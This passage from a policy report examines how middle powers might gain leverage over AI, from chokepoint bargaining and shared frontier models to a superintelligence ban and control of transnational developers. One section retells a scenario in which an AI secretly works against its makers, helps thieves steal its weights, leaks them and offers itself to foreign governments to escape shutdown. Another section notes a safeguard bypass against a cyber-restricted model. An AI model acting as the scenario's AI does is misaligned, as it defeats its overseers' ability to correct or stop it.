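The defection removes 85% of the leverage, mainly because it shortens the embargo from 18 months to six. If the target also has a six-month stockpile, the threat gives no leverage. The stockpile has to cover only 70% of the target's use, so it lasts more than eight months, and by then the defector has replaced the rest of the lost supply.

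These figures overstate the coalition's strength. After six months the defector has taken over the whole market, and the loyal members may never win their customers back. Each member can foresee this, so each has a reason to defect first. In high-bandwidth memory, Micron would be the defector even if South Korea's two companies held firm.

### Retaliation and American protection

The formula also omits retaliation by the target. In Leicht's view, the United States could impose tariffs on unrelated goods, stop sharing intelligence, reduce its support for Ukraine, or withhold chips and AI coding agents. In the example, retaliation that cost the coalition another €8 billion a month for 18 months would cancel all €144 billion of its leverage. Leicht admits that no clever AI policy solves this problem, and that countries would need to be more powerful in general.

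Many middle powers that control chokepoints depend on the United States most heavily for defense. South Korea and Japan host American troops, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. It is hard to imagine a South Korean president cutting off memory chips to the country that helps defend Seoul from North Korea. Abandoning South Korea would hurt the United States too, especially in a contest with China, but both governments know that South Korea has much more to lose.

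Farrell raises a different objection, based on an article he wrote with Abraham Newman and Yeling Tan. When one country strengthens its chokepoints to feel safer, others feel threatened and do the same, until everyone is less secure. For example, China might answer the MATCH Act by withholding rare-earth metals. Middle powers may be especially vulnerable to such escalation because they trade with both sides and can't make everything at home.

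### Leverage in an automated economy

Faster AI progress makes scarce components more valuable, but AI can also help engineers design substitutes, and robots could eventually speed up construction of the factories needed to make them. The middle powers that supply these components might therefore gain leverage for several years and then see it collapse.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* assumes that access to AI capabilities will overwhelmingly determine geopolitical outcomes, especially once AI does most AI research. If so, chokepoints matter mainly before that point. Forethought also expects middle powers to lose leverage the longer they wait, but sees a chance that they will stay important indefinitely, because AI needs factories, workers and expertise to create wealth, and most of these are outside the United States. This is less likely if robots can do the physical work,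 since the United States could then build many of the factories itself.

### Other ways to gain control over AI

Bargaining with chokepoints is only one option. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, describes four paths to "sovereign AI", meaning the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with a country's own interests, which it calls specialise, align, share and hedge.

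A middle power can specialise by dominating one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands does. This takes large investments and a good guess about what AI will need in ten years. The country must also keep what it has built. Chatham House regards Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

Countries without a speciality can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States. This gives them quick access to good technology but leaves them vulnerable if the superpower changes its policy. They can also pool money and negotiate as a group, which works only if the members trust one another. A third option is to hedge, as Japan does, by combining American chips and cloud services with some models of its own. Hedging makes it easier to change suppliers, but it requires a lot of expertise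 and may make every supplier suspicious.

The paths can be combined. A Japanese government that can switch to another AI model is better placed to bargain over photoresist because it has less to lose if the talks fail.

### Planning value

Middle powers are unlikely to impose a full embargo, but they may well bargain quietly, and much of the preparation costs little. Their most urgent decision is whether to let foreign buyers acquire companies that could become chokepoints, since a sale is hard to reverse. Leicht and Chatham House recommend screening such purchases. Chatham House also suggests auditing the supply chain to find one or two strengths worth investing in.

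Suppose the audit and a small negotiating team cost €50 million, losing the best models for a year would cost the country €20 billion, and preparation would reduce that loss by a tenth. The work would then pay for itself if the chance of such a loss were above 2.5%. These figures are invented, but a brief cut-off has already happened once.

Governments that want to bargain together should first agree not to take each other's customers during an embargo. In the worked example, keeping the third member loyal would help far more than anything else the coalition could do. The agreement would need to cover companies as well as governments and compensate whichever member loses the most sales. If even close allies can't agree on this, they should plan to hedge instead.

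The best early signs of shrinking leverage are a growing American stockpile and a rising market share for Micron. Planners should also watch the MATCH Act, which would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to decide whether to adopt the American rules. They could offer to do so in exchange for a written guarantee of access to American models, a much milder move than threatening to stop selling machines. The two governments would have to draft that guarantee before the vote, because 150 days is very little time to agree on one with each other and then with Washington.

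## Middle powers building a shared frontier model or setting joint limits

Some middle powers might not want to rely on a guarantee of access to American models, because it is only as reliable as the government that gives it. They could build a frontier model together, so that nobody could cut them off. Or they could agree on limits to how advanced AI may become and try to impose them on everyone, including the United States and China. One coalition would struggle to do both, since it could hardly demand that others stop while training its own frontier model.

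### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the main case for building a shared frontier model. It describes a choice between dependency and weakness. Countries that buy American or Chinese systems risk having the supplier copy their data, worsen the service or withdraw it, while countries that avoid those systems fall behind economically and militarily. Open models help only as long as foreign governments let companies publish them, and running separate national projects means paying for the same work several times.

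The members would be "bridge powers", countries that have significant talent, data and compute but can't sustain frontier development alone. The memo doesn't list them. Members would pool their data centres to train shared models. This makes economic sense because training a model costs the same however many people use it. The cost of running it does rise with use, and each country could pay for its own use. Members would also share the cost of hiring experts to label data.

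Most of the researchers would work at a few core sites, because one laboratory per member country would spread them too thinly. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would receive access in proportion. Governments would oversee the project but leave daily decisions to appointed leaders. The main precedents are the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus.

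Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and they take this as evidence that the talent exists. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the count includes people who left home decades ago and have spent their careers in California.

### What it would cost

After the American cut-off in June, Leicht (2026), who generally favours access deals, estimated in *The Moonshot* that a serious attempt to build a shared frontier model would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

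| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Cheaper electricity and other payments to keep voters on side | 80 |
| Staff, including about 150 senior researchers on very high pay | 65 |
| Buying the best teams from existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented chips and state supercomputers until the new sites open | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
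| Foreign AI coding agents | 3 |

Leicht warns that individual figures could be badly wrong, but expects the order of magnitude to be right. Abecassis and colleagues project that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion. Their figures are so much lower than Leicht's mainly because they cover one run and one cluster, while a laboratory also has to pay for years of experiments, the AI agents that do much of its research, and its staff. They project $1.1 billion for a 2026 training run, although they note that Anthropic's chief executive expected $5–10 billion. Leicht's total is probably closer to what it would cost to compete.

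The blueprint's timetable has also slipped. It relied on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, being ready by 2027. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the European Commission opened the tender only in July 2026, and the first sites will probably not operate until mid-2028. The five together would hold only about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan.

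Middle powers could afford the project. Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the EU, Canada and Australia, which together produce roughly $25 trillion a year. The project would cost $125 billion a year, or 0.5% of their GDP. The share would fall to about 0.36% if Britain, Japan and South Korea joined, and rise to about 1.2% if only Germany, France and Canada paid.

Even if middle powers can afford to build a frontier model, it may not be competitive. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Leicht replies that those companies need most of their chips to serve customers, whereas a new project could use nearly all of its chips for research. That is a fair point about the first few years, but the advantage would shrink once governments and businesses started relying on the model.

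Finance ministries also have no easy way to raise such sums together. Brookings estimates that existing European and national instruments can provide tens of billions of dollars. New common borrowing would need the agreement of all EU members and would probably face a court challenge. In the June interview, Leicht expected the price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

### Is second place worth having?

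Abecassis and colleagues argue that the partnership would be worthwhile even if it never caught up, because it would bring researchers home and leave members with better data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks a partnership that never caught up would fail at its purpose. If Washington restricts access to the best AI, a weaker model won't protect anyone, and if it doesn't, members could have bought American models instead.

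Leicht's argument leaves out a cut-off of a few weeks, which is the case that has occurred. A slightly older model would have kept hospitals and ministries running during it. But a published Chinese model could provide the same protection at almost no cost, so guarding against short cut-offs is a poor reason to spend $500 billion. The full project makes sense mainly for a government that expects a long lockout and thinks the best models will be decisive.

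Brookings recommends a smaller effort in which middle powers would share some training and compute but concentrate on AI for robots, power grids, hospitals and railways, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. Japan's Noetra project, with 44 investors, is already developing models of this kind. Its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips would still depend on American export policy.

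### An agreement to stop superintelligence

The most detailed plan for limit-setters comes from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI. It would work as follows:

1. Members accept a ban on developing superintelligence and let others check that they are keeping to it. For the checks, the plan suggests using the monitoring rules in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. As MIRI's *Summary* explains, members would also take measures at home so that others could verify the limits on research.
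2. The agreement takes effect when its members have at least 20% of the world's GDP and at least 20% of its population. It doesn't need either superpower.
3. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of their AI services.
4. If an outsider crosses a published red line, all members impose the same penalty at once. Penalties begin with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation.
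5. In extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to use force in self-defence.

The population threshold would prevent the rich democracies from starting the agreement alone. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30% of world GDP but only about 9% of the world's people. The EU and India together could just about start the agreement. India's position therefore matters more than that of any country in Leicht's coalition, and India may not want to give up a technology that others already have.

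The drafters hope that membership becomes more attractive as the coalition grows, because outsiders lose more trade. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have to follow. At the start, though, the coalition's economy could be smaller than America's, which is about a quarter of the world's. A trade war between them would hurt the members at least as much as it hurt America.

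The drafters accept that even complete isolation may fail if a superpower believes it is close to total victory, so they include the use of force. The legal basis for this is doubtful. A treaty can't take away the rights of countries that haven't signed it, and few governments would agree that training a model is an armed attack. Threats to sabotage AI projects also raise deterrence problems that are much more serious for nuclear-armed states.

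The plan has possible allies inside the United States. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But voters who agree with that may still resent a foreign embargo that raises prices.

### Vassal's Wager

The drafters reject a simpler strategy they call Vassal's Wager, in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins the race and then respects its sovereignty. If the winner had a decisive strategic advantage, its ally could not stop it from breaking its promise.

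A middle power that bets on a patron needs several things to go right. Suppose the patron has a 50% chance of winning the AI race, an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI if it wins, an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophic war along the way, and a 70% chance of treating its ally well afterwards. The bet would then have about a 22% chance of succeeding (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7). These probabilities are invented, but more generous ones would still leave a large chance of failure.

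This doesn't make the agreement a better choice. Unless the agreement stops the race, a country that refuses the wager still suffers if someone else's AI escapes control or the superpowers go to war. If the agreement fails, the country will also have spent years sanctioning the eventual winner and can expect worse treatment than a loyal ally. A government that thinks the agreement has a 2% chance of success could reasonably prefer the wager, even if it dislikes both.

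The wager is also less one-sided if no country gains a decisive advantage, because an ally that kept its factories and armed forces would still have something to bargain with.

### What could break the coalitions

A shared model is easier to protect from free riders than a shared limit. The countries that build a model can withhold it from those that didn't help pay for it, unless they publish its weights. But if countries that set joint limits stop another country from building a dangerous superintelligence, every country benefits, including those that kept trading with the one trying to build it. The agreement's trade restrictions are meant to make staying out expensive, but they have little effect until many countries have joined.

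Leicht thinks a well-run project could release a frontier model about two years after its launch, but members might spend much of that time arguing about where to base the project. Brookings suggests requiring a supermajority to approve major spending, so that no single country can block it to extract concessions, and leaving technical decisions to professionals. Countries that set joint limits would need to decide even faster. Fixed penalties mean they don't have to negotiate each response, but somebody still has to declare that an outsider has broken a limit. The EU, for example, normally needs all 27 governments to agree before it imposes sanctions.

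Leicht describes hiring from American laboratories as a more or less legal form of industrial espionage, since new staff bring techniques with them. This may not work for long, because laboratories increasingly keep their teams separate. The coalition would also be vulnerable to espionage, because its secrets would be spread across several countries and a spy would need to get into only one of them. Countries setting joint limits would have to find secret projects inside superpowers that won't admit their inspectors. Britain, Canada and Australia get much of their intelligence from the United States, so they might have to rely on one of the countries they were trying to restrain.

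**Bilateral deals** are probably the greatest danger to both coalitions. Washington could undermine either one by offering a member something better. Leicht imagines Britain being offered huge data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls, and doubts that it would refuse. If each member of a six-member coalition had an independent 10% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all six would stay for four years would be only 8%. With three members it would be 28%, so a smaller coalition may be more stable, although the EU would need to keep its own members together to count as one.

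Builders can partly deter members from leaving by making them pay most of their contribution upfront, with no refunds. Limit-setters can't do this, because their contribution is a continuing refusal to trade. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, objects that the limit-setters' plan has no off-ramps and offers great rewards for defection. One of the plan's drafters has conceded that the first version didn't deal with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, adding that members would also have to believe sincerely that superintelligence could destroy them or end their independence. That seems right, but it is a lot to ask of governments that change every few years.

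Builders are more exposed in another way, because they need American chips, and American coding agents until they have their own. Leicht proposes protecting these supplies with chokepoint threats, but this would use up leverage that members might want for something else. Forethought advises middle powers against developing their own frontier AI because it thinks catching up with the United States would be very hard.

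### What governments have done in 2026

Canada has done the most to promote cooperation among middle powers. At Davos in January, Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed "variable geometry", in which different groups of countries work together on different issues. *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that the aim in AI is to spare countries from having to choose between great powers and giant cloud companies. In June, Carney published a national AI strategy and warned that others could turn AI into a weapon against Canadians (South China Morning Post, *Canada PM unveils AI strategy, warns of foreign dominance*, 2026). Canada has also formed an AI alliance with Germany, which was on display at a September conference (Hogg, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*, 2026).

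Middle powers' spending falls far short of their ambitions. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Canada has committed C$2 billion to compute, while Meta has committed C$13 billion to a single data centre in Alberta.

Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future at a summit in Montreal on October 30. Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026) reports that the two sides have concluded a digital trade agreement and that Canada has joined Europe's shared supercomputing programme, which gives Canadian researchers and businesses access to the German supercomputer JUPITER. JUPITER has about 24,000 AI chips, less than 1% of the number in Leicht's plan. The two sides still have to negotiate Canada's place in the next EU research programme and the meaning of its proposed "associate membership" of the EU. Canada and the European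 Union (2026) also promised "joint work" on the cloud services, compute and models behind AI, but that is still far from a joint laboratory.

Many of the same governments have also joined a US-led coalition. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and, since late June, the EU. Another 2026 document, the US AI Opportunity Statement, has 35. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department would tell those 35 signatories that joining Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The obvious target is a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter.

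Britain has made the clearest proposal about limits, though so far it is only a statement. On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office published "We need to draw a line in the sand", in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact would depend on persuading them, whereas Conjecture and ControlAI's coalition would try to force them.

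### Planning value

The immediate decision for builders is whether to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a long American lockout would cost the founding members $7.5 trillion, and that a $500 billion project had a 30% chance of preventing that loss. Starting now would be worthwhile only if the chance of a lockout were above about 22%. Few treasuries would accept a probability that high after one short cut-off.

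Preparation is a much easier decision. If six months of delay costs $100 billion, and there is a 2% chance that the coalition will eventually go ahead, work that saves six months is worth about $2 billion on average. The best way to prepare is to secure permits and grid connections for data centre sites in advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Leicht's project would need 5–6 gigawatts, so at the same rate a year's delay would cost at least $25–30 billion. If the governments never built a model, they could rent the sites to American companies.

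guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, suggests that middle powers first try pooling their existing leverage to negotiate for access. If they can't hold together for that, they will have found out without spending $500 billion. A second American cut-off, lasting months instead of weeks, would be the clearest signpost that they need the larger project. A ban on using American coding agents to develop rival models would be another, and it would also make the project harder.

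The full agreement against superintelligence is of little use to a single government in its planning today, because early members would risk retaliation long before they had enough power to deter anyone. A shared definition of what counts as crossing a red line would require little of governments and would also be useful in a US–China deal. Serious interest from India would be the best early sign that the coalition could reach its threshold. Governments that want limits should bring a measurable one to the Manchester talks, with an agreed response to violations. They have until the 2027 summit to find out which other members would support the proposal.

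## AI companies that no single government controls

A Manchester Compact would bind governments, which would then have to make their AI companies obey it. In this branch, they can't. A transnational developer is a company that builds frontier models and that no single government could stop. To stop a developer, a government has to seize or block something it needs:

- **Staff:** arrest them, or forbid them to work for the company.
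- **Weights:** confiscate the copies, or ban the company from moving them or letting customers use them.
- **Chips:** take over the data centres, or block sales of new chips.
- **Power:** disconnect the sites from the grid.
- **Money:** freeze bank accounts, or forbid investors and customers to pay.
- **Legal home:** replace the directors, or nationalise the company.

An AI company that spreads its assets across countries is independent of any single government only if it could lose everything it has in one country and keep operating. That requires enough researchers, chips and banking services in at least two countries. If its researchers are in London, its chips in Norway and its bank in New York, three governments can each stop it.

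A transnational AI developer could keep operating even if one government turned against it. Most multinationals lack this independence. Microsoft, for example, sells software almost everywhere but obeys American law. A company that has captured its government may write its own regulations, but it still depends on that government.

### The technopolar argument

In 2021 the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that a handful of technology companies were powerful enough to take control of societies, economies and even national security from states. He called this order "technopolar". For example, in 2022 Elon Musk's satellite internet service, Starlink, kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion. When Ukraine then asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces, he refused, and the Pentagon couldn't change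 his mind.

Newman (2026) applies the argument to AI in *The table Carney wants a seat at?* and notes that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because it sets the market value of a whole company against one year of a country's output and leaves out Germany's powers to tax and arrest people.

The usual reply is that technology companies need land, electricity and chips, which they have only because states protect their property, approve power lines and let chips cross borders. By 2025, Bremmer had come to accept much of this. His *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* argues that AI and other frontier technologies couldn't grow without state support, and that some technology leaders had therefore moved from trying to escape the state to trying to capture it.

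States depend on the companies too. In *How technology is reshaping the world order*, Bradford (2026) argues that governments are reluctant to rein in the companies because they are important to economic growth and national security. So a government might be able to stop a company but not dare to. The Crimea episode doesn't settle whether a government could stop one, because Bremmer describes an attempt to persuade Musk, not a legal order. In June 2026, the US government did give an AI company an order.

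### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its best model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which cites Axios, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

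| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The Commerce Department forbids Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Anthropic switches both off for everyone. |
| June 23 | An American customer with employees in Canada sues the government. |
| June 26 | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls. |
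| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 around the world. |

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on a Friday and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. Its older models stayed available.

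The legal basis was new and doubtful. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something, effective immediately. He cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

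Both powers concern exports, and it isn't clear that answering a question over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible government reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. But under the department's past guidance, potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

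**Foreign users** had no say in the order. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was extending access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to Winter-Levy and colleagues. Britain asked for an exemption, but Washington said there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut them off a "kill switch". The order may well not have been a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally, as *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues, but British users still lost access.

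### Who held power

Washington clearly had more power than Anthropic. The government's request failed, but its order worked within hours despite a weak legal basis. To get its models back, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to major new models, staff to work with its testers, and significant compute. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Later that month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after only a request.

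Some other forms of pressure had worked less well, because Anthropic could afford to lose the government as a customer but had to obey export law. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and a funding round still valued it at $965 billion (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

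The episode is weaker evidence about how a more defiant company would behave. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the order but supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process. The order also applied only to foreigners, so American employees could presumably have kept using the models to develop new ones. The episode showed that the government could stop a company from selling a model, but it didn't test whether the government could stop the company from building a better one.

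Another company, Amazon, may have helped bring about the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. According to S&P Global, an official testified that the government based the order on its own assessment, not on a phone call. If Amazon's warning did influence the order, the episode fits Bremmer's later picture, in which state and corporate power are hard to separate.

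Other governments have much less control over Anthropic. In September, the company declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). The refusal didn't last, since the institute's December report, "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor", covers a pre-release test of a later model. But Britain had to rely on Anthropic's cooperation, while Washington could give the company an order.

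### If a frontier company tried to leave

In late June, Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Stanciuc 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). A frontier company could accept such an offer, and Washington could try to stop it.

The company's weights would be its easiest asset to move. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the asset that export controls most clearly cover, so sending them abroad after a letter like Lutnick's would probably be illegal. If the company published the weights, no one could recall them, but its competitors would have them too.

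The US government couldn't easily stop an AI company's staff from leaving the country, and customs checks couldn't detect the know-how they took with them. The government could restrict their work abroad, as it did in 2022 when it required Americans to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories. *US AI giants are flocking to London* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding in London, so some staff wouldn't have to move.

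The plan would probably fail over access to chips. The company would probably rent most of them from American cloud companies, which would have to obey American orders even in their European data centres. By Epoch AI's estimates, only about 18% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up outside the United States and China, spread among many owners. The US government could also refuse licences for new Nvidia chips and claim authority over many chips made abroad with American technology.

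The US government couldn't disconnect a data centre in Austria, but it wouldn't need to, because a company that moved there would lose its American power supply and have to wait for its host to connect new sites. Europe's planned AI gigafactories are already running late.

Washington could cut off much of the company's money by forbidding American investors and customers to deal with it. American sanctions law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, but the company could run out of money before a court decided. Investors already have reason to worry. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how the June order complicated Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public.

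Changing the company's legal home would take the least physical work. The company could register a new firm in Vienna within weeks, but American courts would still have authority over the old one, including its offices, contracts and patents. The US government could also block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds.

An American AI company that moved suddenly to Europe would probably arrive with an excellent research team but far too few chips. It would have a better chance if it spent five years building laboratories and data centres there with American approval, and later refused to come back. But its new European home state could then give it orders, just as Washington had. To be independent of both governments, it would need a complete laboratory on each side of the Atlantic, at roughly twice the cost, and the two governments would have to be unwilling to act together.

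A company is more likely to escape government control by making itself indispensable. If the armed forces, banks and hospitals all ran on one model that no competitor could match, switching it off would hurt the government as much as the company. In June, Washington could act without serious harm to itself because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models kept working.

### Several companies almost level

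AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells *AI 2027* with three strong American companies instead of one. OpenBrain is only a month ahead of its rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs.

Each company fears that the others will overtake it if it slows down. The companies also release powerful models earlier because they need revenue and investment to pay for compute. One of NeuroMorph's models removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four patients die. The public outcry makes Congress and the White House pay attention while there is still time to act.

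Having more companies also produces a wider variety of AIs. OpenBrain's Agent-4 secretly works against its makers, while Elaris's Elara-3 is mostly aligned. The president can more easily order Agent-4 shut down because Elara-3 can replace it. The president then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government power over private industry, to transfer most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which has already merged with NeuroMorph. The enlarged Elaris spends 20% of its compute on alignment and control, compared with the 3% OpenBrain had spent on safety.

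In the scenario, no company defies Washington, but the AI Agent-4 does. It helps Chinese hackers steal its weights, later leaks them online, and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries, including India, Brazil and Russia, start using it. Agent-4 passes the asset test better than any company could because each host country supplies its own chips, power and legal protection, so no single government can seize them all.

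The number of companies doesn't explain all of this. The scenario also changes Agent-4's behaviour from *AI 2027*, where it doesn't resist being shut down. The scenario's author is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, finds the events a bit too fast and too optimistic. Still, the basic trade-off is convincing. When companies are nearly level, a government can replace any one of them, but it is hard for any of them to be careful on its own. A company far ahead would have more time for safety and be harder to switch off.

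### Planning value

An AI developer is unlikely to become fully independent of governments while it needs so many American chips. But many governments already face a milder version of the problem, in which a developer obeys only its home state, and they should plan for it.

A regulator may be unable to take a dangerous model off the market if it runs on servers abroad, though laws are often written as if it could. A Brazilian regulator, for example, might fine a company's local office or block its website, but the model would keep running in Virginia. Regulators should therefore list the assets they can reach, starting with data centres in their own country. The US government has a different weakness, because its power over remote access may not survive a court case. If it wants to use that power to enforce a treaty, Congress should first write it into law.

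Contracts need a clause for when the supplier wants to provide a model but its government forbids it. Singapore's October agreement with Anthropic on AI safety and model evaluation, described in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026), can't override an American export order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises customers to find every system that uses a frontier model, including any that switch to the newest version automatically.

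Suppose a ministry would lose €1 million a day without its main AI model, and a tested substitute would prevent 80% of that loss. An 18-day cut-off would cost €18 million without the substitute and €3.6 million with it. A substitute costing €1 million would be worth buying if the chance of such a cut-off were above about 7%. All these figures except the 18 days are invented.

The clearest sign that an AI company had become independent of any single government would be that it kept a copy of its best model's weights, and enough chips to train the next model, in a second country under separate ownership. Another sign to watch for is a government exempting a company from a safety rule because it can't do without the company's model.

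Emergency plans should name the official who can give the developer a binding order. For most of the best models, that is a US official. A foreign government that can only make requests should agree in advance on whom to call and what evidence that person would need. It could test the plan by switching off its main model on a Friday evening, with 90 minutes' notice, and seeing which services stop.

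## Open and decentralised development without a home state

A government can order a company to withdraw a model, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. In this branch, capable models spread so widely, or come from so many places, that no government can take them away.

### Four kinds of openness

"Open" or "decentralised" AI can mean any of four things:

- **Open weights:** a company trains a model in its own data centres and publishes the weights, as Moonshot does with Kimi. Outsiders can't repeat the training if the company keeps its data and code private.
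- **Open-source development:** the developers publish the data, code and training records too. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, describes a 535-billion-parameter model whose developers have posted all of this online since training began in August.
- **Decentralised training:** many owners in different places train one model together over ordinary internet connections.
- **Decentralised use:** people run a centrally trained model on their own machines. With BigScience's *Petals*, each user loads part of a model and relies on strangers' computers for the rest. It produces up to six tokens (short pieces of text) a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is enough for a chatbot.

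| | A government can no longer | It can still |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Withdraw a published model | Stop a company at home from publishing the next one |
| Open-source development | Keep the method secret | Close the data centre or cut off the money |
| Decentralised training | End the training by closing one site | Act against the organisers and the largest contributors |
| Decentralised use | Switch the model off at a central server | Stop the original developer from making a better one |

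Marin is about as open as a project can be, but it would be easy to stop. Its computing power is a gift from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the training runs on 11 racks of Nvidia hardware. Those racks hold 792 chips, and a single court order could probably cover all of them.

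Large companies may also spread training across several sites, mainly to find enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet. The difference matters to governments because a company with a dozen sites still has one head office that they can give orders to.

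### Why training usually happens in one place

During training, thousands of chips each process a different batch of text and calculate how the weights should change. They must combine their changes before starting the next batch, or their copies of the model will diverge. The chips do this several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

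Data centres use special networks to connect their chips. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second between chips in the same server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers. Home connections are roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a 671-billion-parameter model in the usual way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

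Failures are another problem, because in ordinary training one broken chip can stall all the others. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A data centre can restart from a saved copy, but a network of volunteers would lose machines so often that it would spend most of its time restarting.

### Many local steps, then a small exchange

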